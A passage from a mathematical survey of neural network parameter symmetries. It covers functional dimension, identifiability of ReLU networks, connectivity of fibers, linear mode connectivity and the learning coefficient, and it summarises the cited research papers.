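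To measure redundancy at a single parameter vector, Grigsby and colleagues count the independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter the function. Choose a finite set of inputs $X$ and differentiate the network's outputs on $X$ with respect to all $N$ parameters. This gives a Jacobian matrix with one column per parameter. The *functional dimension* is the largest rank that any choice of $X$ produces,

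$$\dim_{\text{fun}}(\theta) = \max_X\ \operatorname{rank}\,\frac{\partial f_\theta(X)}{\partial\theta},$$

where $X$ contains only inputs at which the network varies smoothly with its parameters. If the functional dimension is the same at all nearby parameter vectors, the fiber there has dimension $N - \dim_{\text{fun}}(\theta)$.

Each hidden unit has one rescaling direction, along which no output changes however many inputs $X$ contains, so the rank, and therefore the functional dimension, is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has $9 + 4 = 13$ parameters, so its functional dimension is at most $13 - 3 = 10$.

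On a training set the rank can be much lower, since it can't exceed the number of examples times the number of outputs. Grigsby and colleagues point out that every gradient descent step lies in a subspace of at most this dimension. The rank on the training set equals the rank of the neural tangent kernel, the matrix of inner products between the parameter gradients of the outputs.

The functional dimension varies across parameter space, as in the seven-parameter network described earlier, and it can even vary within a single fiber. Take two hidden layers of one unit each,

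$$f(x) = v\,\sigma(u\,\sigma(wx+b) + c) + d,$$

which has six parameters, and consider the zero function. If $u$ and $c$ are both negative, the second unit never activates, because the first unit's output is never negative. The network then outputs $d$ for every input, so the functional dimension is 1 and the fiber, given by $d = 0$, has dimension 5. The network also computes zero when $w = u = c = 1$ and $b = v = d = 0$. Near that point, $v$ and $d$ change the function in two independent ways. The functional dimension is therefore 2, and the fiber has dimension only 4.

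This variation requires special coincidences in a tanh network but not in a ReLU network. A tanh network's outputs are analytic functions of its parameters, so the Jacobian has the same rank at almost every parameter vector and a lower rank at the exceptions. Grigsby and colleagues prove that a ReLU network's output is piecewise polynomial in the parameters and the input, with finitely many pieces. Which polynomial applies depends on which units are active, and the rank can change from one piece to the next.

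### How hidden symmetries arise

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe several mechanisms that produce extra redundancy in deeper ReLU networks. The simplest is a dead unit in the second hidden layer or later. The previous layer's outputs are never negative, so a unit whose incoming weights and bias are all negative outputs zero on every input. If the unit has 10 incoming weights and 10 outgoing ones, small changes to any of its 21 parameters leave the network's function unchanged. Rescaling already accounts for one of these 21 directions, so the functional dimension falls 20 below the ceiling. If the signs are random and independent, such a unit is dead in this way with probability $2^{-11}$, or about 1 in 2,000. With only three incoming weights, the probability is 1 in 16.

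A single weight can also be redundant. This happens when it connects two units that are never active on the same input. Consider

$$\sigma\big(\sigma(-x) + u\,\sigma(x-1) - 1\big).$$

For every $u \le 0$, this equals $\sigma(-x-1)$. The unit behind the weight $u$ is active only when $x > 1$, and the outer unit is active only when $x < -1$. The two are never active on the same input, so varying $u$ within this range doesn't change the output, even though no unit is dead.

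A later layer can also erase detail that an earlier layer created. If several regions with different slopes all produce negative inputs to a later unit, that unit turns them into a single flat region. The parameters that determined those slopes then have less effect on the function, or none.

The outputs of a hidden layer may occupy only part of the space available to them. If the outputs of a layer of width 10 always lie in a six-dimensional subspace, adding any vector perpendicular to that subspace to the incoming weights of a unit in the next layer doesn't change the unit's input. This gives four redundant directions for each unit.

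To estimate how common these effects are, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick approximated the functional dimension of randomly initialized networks of different shapes. Their results suggest that the probability of having no hidden symmetries falls toward 0 as networks get deeper and rises toward 1 as the width and the input dimension grow together. The mechanisms above may explain this, since each added layer gives units more chances to switch off or erase earlier detail, while a unit with many incoming weights is unlikely to have all of them negative. The estimates rely on the rank of the Jacobian, which detects only redundancies that allow continuous movement, so they miss isolated ones such as the two forms of the bump. The experiment also covers only networks at initialization, and training could create or remove any of these redundancies.

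### Which ReLU networks are identifiable

Even in deep ReLU networks, some functions determine their parameters up to permutation and rescaling. The proofs reconstruct the weights from the places where the function changes slope. With two inputs, each first-layer unit produces a kink along a straight line in the input plane. A second-layer unit's kink follows a line that bends wherever it crosses a first-layer line, because a first-layer unit switches on or off there. So where kinks from different layers cross, the one that continues straight belongs to the earlier layer.

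David Rolnick and Konrad Kording (2020) used this geometry in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*. Their method requires that the kinks of every pair of units in adjacent layers cross, and that the function changes slope at each kink in the part of the input space they examine. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, interpret the result more cautiously than some earlier accounts. They read it as showing uniqueness only among parameters that satisfy the same geometric conditions, and as leaving open on which side of its kink each unit in the last hidden layer is active. The bump is an example of this last ambiguity.

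In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert (2020) studied networks with at least two inputs, at least two units in every hidden layer, and widths that never increase from one layer to the next. Grillo and Montúfar report that they proved every such architecture has an open set of parameters that are identifiable among generic parameters. An open set contains all sufficiently small perturbations of each of its points, and generic parameters avoid certain exact coincidences, such as three kink lines meeting at one point. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick obtained a complementary result for networks in which no layer is narrower than the input.

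Grillo and Montúfar remove both restrictions on how the widths change. They prove that every fully connected ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a nonempty open set of identifiable parameters. So each of these architectures attains the upper bound on functional dimension at some parameters.

Their construction adds one layer at a time. In a chosen region of the input space, the first layer's kinks run nearly parallel and don't meet. The units are oriented so that at least one is active at every point of the region, so no part of the input is lost. A kink from the second layer can then cross all the first-layer kinks. The remaining second-layer kinks are small perturbations of this one, so they also cross all the first-layer kinks. The construction continues with the third layer inside a smaller region, where the first layer is linear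 and the second layer's kinks are again nearly parallel.

The last step is to show that no other parameters compute the same function. For generic parameters, the function alone determines whether the geometric conditions hold. Every other generic parameter in the fiber therefore satisfies them too, and the reconstruction applies to it. Genericity also rules out the cancellation that would allow units in the last layer to be reversed. The nongeneric parameters form a set of lower dimension, even after accounting for rescaling, so the functions they compute can't fill an open part of the set of functions. Removing every parameter whose function can also be computed by a nongeneric parameter therefore leaves an open set.

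The method fails if a hidden layer has only one unit. Everything after that layer depends on a single number, so the kinks of later units can't cross in the way the reconstruction requires. Whether such architectures have identifiable parameters remains open.

These theorems don't imply that a typical parameter vector is identifiable. The "most" in Grillo and Montúfar's title refers to architectures, and an open set can be a very small part of parameter space. If a network has at least two hidden layers, the parameters that give it a dead unit also contain an open set, so the same architecture has both identifiable and non-identifiable regions. Removing every superfluous unit doesn't guarantee identifiability either. Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of parameters for which no smaller version of the architecture computes the same function, yet the fiber still has continuous directions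 beyond rescaling. Sussmann's theorem rules this out for tanh networks with one hidden layer.

### The fibers of a three-layer network

For one family of deep ReLU networks, it is known how large the identifiable region is and what the fibers look like outside it. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) describes all generic parameters in each generic fiber for networks with two hidden layers and a linear output layer, where the first hidden layer is no wider than the input. The width condition helps because the first layer can then output every vector with nonnegative entries, so the second layer can be analyzed on a simple, fixed domain.

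The description depends on whether the first layer's kinks are visible in the final function. Each first-layer unit has its kink on a hyperplane in the input space. If some second-layer unit is active at a point on that hyperplane, every other generic parameter in the fiber must have a first-layer unit with the same hyperplane. If no second-layer unit is active on the hyperplane, it is hidden and can vary within the fiber.

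For example, take two inputs and the second-layer unit

$$\sigma\big(\sigma(x_1) - \sigma(x_2) - 1\big).$$

The first-layer unit $\sigma(x_1)$ has its kink at $x_1 = 0$, but the second-layer unit is active only where $x_1 > 1$. The kink is therefore hidden, and it can be shifted if the second layer's bias compensates. For every $t \ge -1$,

$$\sigma\big(\sigma(x_1+t) - \sigma(x_2) - 1 - t\big)$$

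is the same function. If the second layer has several units, the same shift works as long as the hyperplane is hidden from all of them. In every such unit, the weight from the hidden first-layer unit must be positive, while the other weights and the bias are negative.

When the second layer has only one unit, the hidden hyperplane can also change direction. The function above equals

$$\sigma\big(\sigma(x_1-x_2) - \sigma(-x_2) - 1\big),$$

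so the hidden kink has moved from the line $x_1 = 0$ to the line $x_1 = x_2$. A second unit in the second layer prevents this change. Each unit then produces its own visible kink parallel to the hidden hyperplane, and two parallel kinks are enough to fix the direction.

If no first-layer hyperplane is hidden and no unit is dead, the first layer is the same throughout the generic fiber, up to permutation and rescaling. The remaining freedom is in the second layer, and it depends on units that act linearly. A second-layer unit whose incoming weights and bias are all positive is active on every possible input, so the ReLU has no effect on it. Such a unit can supply the linear term needed to reverse another unit. For all nonnegative $h_1$ and $h_2$,

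$$\sigma(h_1-h_2) + \sigma(h_1+2h_2) = \sigma(h_2-h_1) + \sigma(2h_1+h_2).$$

The first unit on each side has the same kink but faces the opposite way, and the linear unit has changed to compensate.

This compensation isn't always possible. If the linear unit were $\sigma(h_1+\tfrac12h_2)$, it would have to become $2h_1-\tfrac12h_2$, which no single linear unit can compute because it is sometimes negative. Having several outputs restricts reversal further. If there are fewer linear units than outputs and fewer than units in the first hidden layer, every other unit must keep its orientation.

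Linear units also give the fiber continuous directions. The bias of a single linear unit can increase while the output bias decreases to compensate. The weights of several linear units can be mixed, as in linear layers, provided that the new weights remain nonnegative. If the number $k$ of linear units is below the same two limits, this part of the fiber has $k^2$ dimensions beyond rescaling. Unlike the shifts of hidden hyperplanes, these directions also produce conservation laws that hold in part of parameter space.

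For first hidden layers with at least two units, Gegenfurtner and colleagues reduce identifiability to a test on signs. Write the incoming weights and bias of each second-layer unit as one row of a table. A generic parameter vector is non-identifiable exactly when at least one of the following holds:

- some row is entirely negative, which makes the unit dead;
- some row is entirely positive, which makes the unit linear;
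- one weight column is entirely positive and every other entry in the table is negative, which hides a first-layer hyperplane.

The test also gives the share of parameter space that is identifiable. In a ball around the origin, all sign patterns take up equal volume. Gegenfurtner and colleagues state simple upper and lower bounds, and counting the patterns directly gives the exact share for hidden widths $n_1$ and $n_2$:

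$$\left(1-2^{-n_1}\right)^{n_2} - n_1\,2^{-(n_1+1)n_2}.$$

With two units in each hidden layer, 53% of parameter space is identifiable, and with ten in each, 99% is. This agrees with the 2023 experiments on width. But if the first hidden layer has only three units, the share falls to 26% when the second has ten and to about two in a million when it has 100, because each additional second-layer unit adds a row whose signs might all be equal. These shares are for weights drawn uniformly from a ball, and training may favor some sign patterns over others.

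The description also gives a polynomial-time test of whether two generic parameter vectors from this family compute the same function. Gegenfurtner and colleagues check whether one vector satisfies the explicit equations and inequalities for the other's fiber. Comparing the functions region by region could take exponentially long, because a network can have exponentially many linear regions. If the first hidden layer is wider than the input, its outputs no longer fill a simple domain, and the number of cases to track may grow exponentially.

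Applying these results to two layers at a time can fail for deeper ReLU networks. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that there are three consecutive ReLU layers for which the first two are identifiable together and so are the last two, but the composition of all three is not. The pairwise approach does work for polynomial networks, where Usevich and colleagues derive the identifiability of a deep network from pairs of neighboring layers.

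The reason is that a pair of layers considered alone can receive inputs that never occur in the full network. Suppose the second layer computes

$$g_1 = \sigma(1+2h_1-h_2), \qquad g_2 = \sigma(1+h_1-h_2).$$

In the full network, $h_1$ is the output of a ReLU and can't be negative, so $g_2$ never exceeds $g_1$ and a third-layer unit $\sigma(g_2-g_1-1)$ is dead. If the second and third layers are considered without the first, $h_1$ can be negative and the same unit is active on some inputs. The second layer alone isn't enough to identify the dead unit either, because the unit's weights and bias are in the third layer.

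### Different hidden representations of the same function

Parameter vectors in the same fiber produce the same outputs, but their hidden units can respond very differently. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience often study a network by comparing its internal responses to different inputs. A common summary is the representational similarity matrix, whose entries are the inner products of the hidden activations for each pair of inputs. If the vector $r_j$ lists the activations of unit $j$ on all the inputs, the matrix is

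$$K = \sum_j r_jr_j^\top.$$

The outgoing weights don't appear in this formula. A unit with zero outgoing weight therefore affects $K$ as much as any other unit with the same activations, although it has no effect on the function.

The effect can be large. For example, the network $f(x) = \sigma(x) - \sigma(-x)$ computes $f(x) = x$. Its hidden activations for the inputs $1$ and $-1$ are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which are perpendicular. Adding a constant unit with activation 10 and outgoing weight zero changes the activations to $(1,0,10)$ and $(0,1,10)$, which raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.99. The function is unchanged, but the two inputs now look nearly identical to someone who examines only the hidden layer.

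Theiss and colleagues prove that in networks with one hidden layer, all the symmetries in their catalog affect the hidden activations through three operations and their inverses: adding a unit's activations, duplicating them, and multiplying them by a nonzero number. To compute its function, a ReLU network needs at least one unit at each kink where the total weight is nonzero, and any other units are optional. The optional part of $K$ can grow with the number of spare units, so wider networks allow more variation for the same function.

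Theiss and colleagues illustrate this with the XOR task, in which the network must report whether exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Gradient descent from random starting points found six different two-unit ReLU networks that solve it. These fall into two families that compute different functions and have nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices. They then took a solution from one family, added a unit with zero outgoing weight, duplicated that unit and rescaled the copies. The network's function did not change, but its similarity matrix became highly correlated with that of the other family. The correlation between two networks' similarity matrices is therefore not a reliable sign of whether they compute the same function, since it can be near zero when they do and high when they don't.

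The extra units in this demonstration were added by hand, so it shows what a fiber contains but not how often training reaches such parameters. A rule that selects among the parameters in a fiber can remove the ambiguity. Theiss and colleagues give conditions under which choosing the smallest-norm parameters determines the similarity matrix uniquely, with each feature weighted by its contribution to the function. In the small example above, this rule would set the constant unit's bias to zero and restore the original similarity of 0.

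## When a fiber is connected

A set is *path-connected* if any two of its points can be joined by a continuous path inside the set. In a path-connected fiber, the parameters can move continuously between any two settings without changing the function the network computes. A *piecewise-linear path* consists of finitely many straight segments.

Irreducible tanh networks have disconnected fibers. By Sussmann's theorem, the fiber of such a network with $h$ hidden units consists of $2^h\,h!$ isolated points, so no path within the fiber joins two of them. For example, two hidden units without biases can compute $f(x) = \tanh(x) - \tanh(2x)$. Swapping the units gives another point of the fiber. Halfway along the straight line between the two points, both incoming weights are 1.5 and both outgoing weights are 0, so the network computes the zero function. Every other path between them also leaves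 the fiber, because the fiber has only eight points.

### Swapping two neurons through a spare unit

A single spare hidden unit changes this. Suppose a network with three tanh units computes $3\tanh(x+1) + 5\tanh(2x)$, and its third unit is blank (all its weights are zero). The table lists each unit as (incoming weight, bias, outgoing weight) while the other two units swap places.

| After segment | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
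|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1, 3) | (2, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 1, 3) | (2, 0, 5) | (1, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 5) | (1, 1, 3) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 5) | (1, 1, 3) |
| 6 | (2, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 3) |
| 9 | (2, 0, 5) | (1, 1, 3) | (0, 0, 0) |

In segment 1, the incoming weight and bias of unit 3, the blank unit, change to match those of unit 1. The output doesn't change because unit 3's outgoing weight is still zero. In segment 2, the outgoing weight moves from unit 1 to unit 3. The output still doesn't change because the two units have identical activations and their outgoing weights always sum to 3. Unit 1 now contributes nothing to the output, so in segment 3 its remaining weights shrink to zero, leaving it blank. The same three moves then carry the second neuron into position 1, and repeating them carries the first neuron from position 3 into position 2.

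A similar path flips a neuron's signs. The blank unit's incoming weight and bias change to the negatives of the original neuron's, and its outgoing weight goes from 0 to $-v$ while the original neuron's goes from $v$ to 0. Moving a neuron into the blank unit and back, with one sign flip on the way, takes six segments.

*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) uses these moves to prove that the fiber of every reducible parameter vector is connected in a tanh network with one hidden layer. The path first blanks a redundant unit in at most two segments. Another unit or the output bias takes over the redundant unit's contribution, and the redundant unit's remaining weights then shrink to zero. After blanking every redundant unit, the path flips signs until all the other incoming weights are positive and sorts the units into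 a fixed order. Every parameter vector in the fiber reaches the same final form, so any two are connected through it.

The 24 planes, 24 curved surfaces and 48 lines described in the previous section therefore form one connected set. In a network with 100 hidden units, the fiber of a function that needs all 100 consists of about $10^{188}$ separate points, but the fiber is connected if the function needs only 99.

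With a single spare unit, the neurons have to move one at a time, and the path may need many segments. If half the hidden units are enough to compute the function, Farrugia-Roberts proves that seven segments always suffice, however wide the network is. Many neurons can then move at once:

1. Shift outgoing weights so that each neuron of the function occupies one unit and the redundant units contribute nothing.
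2. Give some of the redundant units the incoming weights of neurons that are in the way.
3. Shift those neurons' outgoing weights to the copies.
4. Set the incoming weights in the vacated positions to their final values.
5. Shift the outgoing weights into those positions.
6. Set the incoming weights of the redundant units to their final values.
7. Set all the outgoing weights to their final values.

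The even-numbered segments change only units whose outgoing weight is zero. The width condition guarantees enough redundant units to hold the copies in segment 2. The bound applies to the number of segments, and each segment can be arbitrarily long.

### How extra width joins copies of a minimum

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, count the pieces that such paths connect. They assume smooth activation functions and units with no sign-flip or rescaling symmetry. They also assume that a network of width $r$ is just wide enough to reach zero loss and does so at only one parameter vector, up to permutation, so it has $r!$ isolated minima.

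With one more unit, the corresponding minima form a connected set made of flat pieces. In $(r+1)!$ of these, the zero pieces, one unit has zero outgoing weights. In the other $r(r+1)!/2$, the duplicate pieces, two units share their incoming weights. This gives $6 + 6 = 12$ pieces for $r = 2$ and $24 + 36 = 60$ for $r = 3$. When $r = 3$, each zero piece meets three duplicate pieces, and each duplicate piece meets two zero pieces. In the table's path, segments 1 and 3 lie in two different zero pieces, and segment 2 crosses a duplicate piece.

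In deeper networks, adding one unit to every hidden layer is enough to connect the minima. If the minimal network has three hidden layers of width 4, it has $(4!)^3 = 13{,}824$ isolated minima, and widening each layer to 5 connects them all.

This connected set may not contain every zero-loss parameter vector, but Şimşek and colleagues prove that it does when the data cover the whole input space and the activation function has certain nonzero derivatives at the origin. The logistic sigmoid and softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, don't qualify because both satisfy identities that relate $\sigma(z)$ to $\sigma(-z)$. In an experiment with an activation that qualifies, they trained 50 networks of width 10 to reproduce a network of width 4. All 50 reached a loss below $10^{-16}$, and each of their 500 hidden units was either a copy of one of the four original units or part of a group whose outgoing weights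 summed to zero.

Connected minima can still be hard to reach. When Şimşek and colleagues trained networks of width 5 on a target of width 4, only some of the 50 random initializations led to a global minimum, whereas training at width 45 consistently reached one. They suggest that saddle points are responsible. Duplicating units in a narrower network's critical point produces flat sets of critical points in the wider network. If the minimum width is 30 and the network has 31 units, their formulas imply that each critical point of a width-29 network produces about 6.6 times as many of these sets as there are pieces in the set of global minima. In much wider networks, the pieces outnumber the flat sets. These counts fit the experiments, but they don't determine how often training comes near either one.

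### A disconnected ReLU fiber

ReLU fibers have continuous rescaling directions, but they can still be disconnected. Grigsby and colleagues give the example of $|x|$ in the seven-parameter network from the first section,

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(v_1\,\sigma(w_1x+b_1) + v_2\,\sigma(w_2x+b_2) + c\big).$$

To compute $|x|$, both hidden units must have their kink at zero, so $b_1 = b_2 = 0$, and $c$ must also be zero. The outgoing weights are positive, and either

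$$v_1w_1 = 1,\ v_2w_2 = -1 \qquad\text{or}\qquad v_1w_1 = -1,\ v_2w_2 = 1.$$

In each case, rescaling moves the parameters along a two-dimensional surface. No path within the fiber connects the surfaces, because it would have to take $w_1$ through zero, where $v_1w_1$ can't equal $\pm1$. Swapping the two neurons exchanges the surfaces. Adding a third hidden unit would connect them, because the three moves with a blank unit work for any activation function.

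But a spare unit doesn't always connect the whole fiber of a ReLU network. The triangular bump from the previous section, $\sigma(x) - 2\sigma(x-1) + \sigma(x-2)$, can also be written with all three units facing the other way.

To reverse a unit gradually, the network needs two units at the same kink, one facing each way, so that the outgoing weight can move between them. This changes the linear part of the function, and a second kink has to compensate, which also takes two units. With the third kink, that makes five units in total. A network with four hidden units and an output bias therefore can't move between the two forms without changing the function, although it has a spare unit. A network with five can. Its path passes through

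$$\sigma(x) - \sigma(x-1) - \sigma(1-x) + \sigma(2-x) - 1,$$

where the last unit already faces the other way and the middle kink is halfway through its reversal. The first and middle kinks then complete their reversals together.

### Low-loss paths between different functions

A related property, *mode connectivity*, concerns the loss instead of the function. Two trained networks are mode-connected if a continuous path of low loss joins their parameters. The two networks usually compute different functions, so the path passes through many fibers. Such a path can also connect separate points of a single fiber. For example, if the two-unit tanh network above is trained only on the input 0 with label 0, every parameter vector has zero loss because the network has no biases. The eight points of its fiber are therefore mode-connected, although every path between them changes the function at other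 inputs.

In 2018, Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. independently found simple low-loss curves between separately trained networks. Farrugia-Roberts points out that the function changed along Garipov et al.'s curves, so connected fibers alone can't explain them. According to Şimşek et al., a 2019 theorem by Kuditipudi et al. gives piecewise-linear, low-loss paths between ReLU networks that can lose half their neurons without a significant increase in loss. This condition is much like the one for the seven-segment bound.

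*Linear* mode connectivity requires the straight line between the two networks to have low loss. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, measure how far a pair of networks falls short of this by the loss barrier at the midpoint:

$$L\big(\tfrac12\theta_1 + \tfrac12\theta_2\big) - \tfrac12\big(L(\theta_1) + L(\theta_2)\big).$$

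The barrier is usually high between networks trained from different random initializations. One possible reason is permutation, since the two networks may have learned similar neurons in different positions. Averaging the parameters of $\tanh(x) - \tanh(2x)$ with those of its swapped copy gave the zero function, even though both endpoints computed the same function.

Permutation alignment is meant to undo this before averaging. One method records both networks' activations on the same data, correlates each neuron in one with each neuron in the other, and reorders one network to maximize the total correlation, which leaves its function unchanged. In 2022, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the barrier generally disappears once permutations are accounted for. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes the conjecture as placing independently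 trained solutions in a single, approximately convex region of low loss. Ainsworth and colleagues supported the conjecture in 2023 with a set of alignment methods called Git Re-Basin.

That early evidence depended on width as well as alignment, since the layers of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, had to be 32 times their usual width. Researchers commonly explained this by noting that wider networks have more permutations, which makes a good match more likely. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) challenges this explanation. In its experiments, wide networks were linearly connected without any permutation, as long as the softmax temperature was recalibrated. Recalibration rescales the outputs before the softmax, which changes the classifier's confidence but not its top-ranked class. The paper attributes this result to the merged network's layer outputs, each of which is approximately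 an exponentially weighted sum of the corresponding outputs of the two original networks. So a low barrier after alignment in a very wide network is weak evidence that permutations caused the original barrier.

### Networks built without symmetries

If permutations cause the barrier, it should disappear in networks that don't have them. Lim and colleagues built two kinds of network to test this. In a *W-asymmetric* network, some of each unit's incoming weights are fixed at random values that training can't change, and the pattern of fixed positions differs from unit to unit. Swapping two units would require changing the fixed weights, so permutation is no longer a symmetry. A *σ-asymmetric* network keeps all its weights trainable but replaces the activation function with

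$$\sigma(z) = s(Fz)\odot z,$$

where $s$ is the logistic sigmoid and $F$ is a fixed random matrix. Each unit's output now depends on the inputs to the other units through $F$. Lim and colleagues prove that, with probability one, this activation allows neither permutation nor rescaling.

The experiments used pairs of fully connected networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), ResNets of eight times the usual width trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and graph neural networks trained on a citation dataset. Both networks in a pair had the same fixed weights but different random initializations. Across the three tasks, W-asymmetric networks had the lowest test-loss barriers without alignment, and some had essentially none. Ordinary networks aligned with Git Re-Basin had the next lowest, followed by σ-asymmetric networks, and unaligned ordinary networks had the highest.

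This supports the conjecture, but the W-asymmetric design also required the fixed weights to be much larger than the trained ones, for example with a standard deviation of 1 compared with about 0.03. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the fixed weights' size from that of their positions by also training W-asymmetric networks whose fixed weights were all zero. The pattern of fixed positions still rules out permutations, and Lim and colleagues' proof covers exactly this case. Yet on MNIST the barrier was high, as in ordinary networks, and alignment lowered it about as well as it does there if the zeros are treated as ordinary weights that can move with their units. With large fixed weights, the fully connected networks had low barriers without alignment, and the ResNets did to some degree.

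Removing the exact symmetry had left an approximate one. Real data usually vary in far fewer directions than there are inputs. If a unit can't use a certain pixel, it can often get the same information from neighboring pixels. Two units with different fixed positions can then compute nearly the same functions on the data, so either may take on a given role during training.

To measure how strongly an architecture favors one assignment, Bürgin and colleagues calculate the smallest weight norm with which each unit can compute a given function. Suppose the inputs lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace, and let $p_i$ be the projection of unit $i$'s fixed weights onto it. When the fixed weights dominate, swapping the roles of units $i$ and $j$ raises the squared norm of the trainable weights by approximately

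$$\frac{2}{\mu}\,\|p_i - p_j\|^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the fraction of weights that are trainable. If all the fixed weights are zero, so is this cost. It can also be small when many units share a low-dimensional space, because some of the projections are then bound to lie close together. For $m$ units with random fixed weights, the guaranteed minimum distance scales as $\sqrt{k}\,m^{-2/k}$. With 64 units, this expression is about 0.02 for $k=2$, 1.0 for $k=8$ and 4.4 for $k=32$.

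The barriers followed the same order in an experiment with 64 units and synthetic data. The midpoint's training accuracy was 46.4 percentage points below the endpoints' average for $k=2$, 15.7 below for $k=8$ and 6.1 below for $k=32$. These figures come from only two pairs of networks per setting, but the differences are large.

Changing only the data can also make the barrier appear or disappear. Bürgin and colleagues trained W-asymmetric networks, with the fixed weights set to zero, on 20-dimensional inputs that contained two independent numbers, each copied into $t$ coordinates. With $t = 1$, a unit whose weight on a number's coordinate was fixed at zero couldn't use that number, and the barrier was low. With $t = 10$, roughly two thirds of the units received both numbers, although only about 15% of the incoming weights were trainable, and the barrier was high. The barrier therefore depends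 on whether the units remain interchangeable on the data, so removing exact permutation symmetries isn't enough to remove it.

Even the low barriers with large fixed weights don't isolate the effect of symmetry, because large fixed weights also make each layer respond almost linearly to changes in its trainable weights. This near-linearity by itself makes averaging work better. Bürgin and colleagues prove this for a ReLU layer with Gaussian inputs. If the trained part of each unit is at most $\beta$ times as large as the fixed part, the layer's output along the straight path differs from the average of the endpoint outputs by an amount proportional to $\beta^{3/2}$, relative to the size of the fixed part. The proof doesn't require corresponding units to have learned the same role.

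Separate evidence suggests that units in the same position do learn the same role. As the fixed weights grew, leaving the units in their original order matched the activations of two networks almost as well as the best permutation, while random permutations did much worse. The experiments don't show how much of the reduction in the barrier comes from consistent roles and how much from near-linearity. The near-linearity also makes these networks less like ordinary ones, since their hidden units stay close to the random functions that the fixed weights define. Bürgin and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network in this regime can't approximate certain target functions well.

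## How fast volume shrinks near a fiber: the learning coefficient

The volume of a thickened fiber depends on the tolerance, and the loss gives a natural way to set one. Let $L(\theta)$ now be the expected loss on fresh data, $L_0$ its smallest value, and $W$ a bounded region of parameter space. The volume of parameters with excess loss at most $\varepsilon$ is

$$V(\varepsilon) = \mathrm{vol}\{\theta \in W : L(\theta) \le L_0 + \varepsilon\}.$$

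If the network can compute the target function exactly and the inputs cover the whole input space, the parameters with minimum loss form the target's fiber, and $V(\varepsilon)$ is the volume of the thickened fiber.

When the loss is an analytic function of the parameters, this volume follows a simple law as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, which Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, state as

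$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the *learning coefficient*, a positive rational number, and the whole number $m$ is its *multiplicity*. The constant $c$ depends on the region and on the units of the parameters, but a smooth change of coordinates leaves $\lambda$ and $m$ unchanged. A small $\lambda$ means the volume shrinks slowly. If $\varepsilon$ falls by a factor of 100, the volume falls by a factor of 10 when $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and by a factor of $10^{10}$ when $\lambda = 5$.

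If $W$ is a small neighborhood of one parameter vector, the exponent is the *local* learning coefficient at that vector. A larger region's coefficient is the smallest local value in it, because the part that shrinks most slowly eventually makes up nearly all the volume. Among points with equal $\lambda$, the volume shrinks most slowly near those with the largest $m$.

### An ordinary minimum

Suppose the loss has a single minimum in $d$ parameters and curves upward in every direction. With suitable axes centered at the minimum, the excess loss is approximately $a_1z_1^2 + \dots + a_dz_d^2$, with every $a_i$ positive. The parameters with excess loss at most $\varepsilon$ then fill an ellipsoid whose half-axes are $\sqrt{\varepsilon/a_i}$, so

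$$V(\varepsilon) \approx \frac{c_d\,\varepsilon^{d/2}}{\sqrt{a_1a_2\cdots a_d}},$$

where $c_d$ is the volume of the unit ball. Therefore $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$. The curvatures $a_i$ affect only the constant. A minimum ten times as flat in every direction has a larger volume at each $\varepsilon$, but the volume shrinks at the same rate.

The formula fails if any $a_i$ is zero, as Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local*. In a neural network with a continuous symmetry, some $a_i$ is zero at nearly every minimum, because the loss is constant along the orbit.

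### Resolution of singularities

There is one other kind of loss for which the volume is easy to calculate. Suppose the excess loss is a product of even powers, $u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$, and the volume element is $|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|\,du$. If only $u_1$ appears, the condition is $|u_1| \le \varepsilon^{1/2k_1}$, and integrating $|u_1|^{h_1}$ over this interval gives a multiple of $\varepsilon^{(h_1+1)/2k_1}$. With several variables, the smallest exponent dominates,

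$$\lambda = \min_j \frac{h_j+1}{2k_j},$$

and $m$ is the number of variables that attain it. Each additional variable in the tie contributes one factor of $-\log\varepsilon$.

Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that changes of coordinates can bring every analytic function into this form, one patch at a time. This is called resolution of singularities. *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Murfet and Wei, 2023) describes how it determines $\lambda$ for any analytic loss. Each patch gives a value, and the smallest of these is the learning coefficient.

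For example, substituting $x = u$ and $y = uv$ turns the sum $x^2 + y^2$ into the product $u^2(1+v^2)$, and the area element $dx\,dy$ becomes $|u|\,du\,dv$. The factor $1+v^2$ is never zero, so it doesn't affect the exponent. So $k = 1$ and $h = 1$, which gives $\lambda = 2/2 = 1$, as expected for an ordinary minimum in two parameters.

The network $f(x) = uvx$ with target zero needs no substitution. Its loss is proportional to $u^2v^2$, so $k_1 = k_2 = 1$ and $h_1 = h_2 = 0$. Both variables give $\tfrac12$, and therefore $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and $m = 2$. In the square where $|u|$ and $|v|$ are at most 1, the exact area for the loss $(uv)^2$ is

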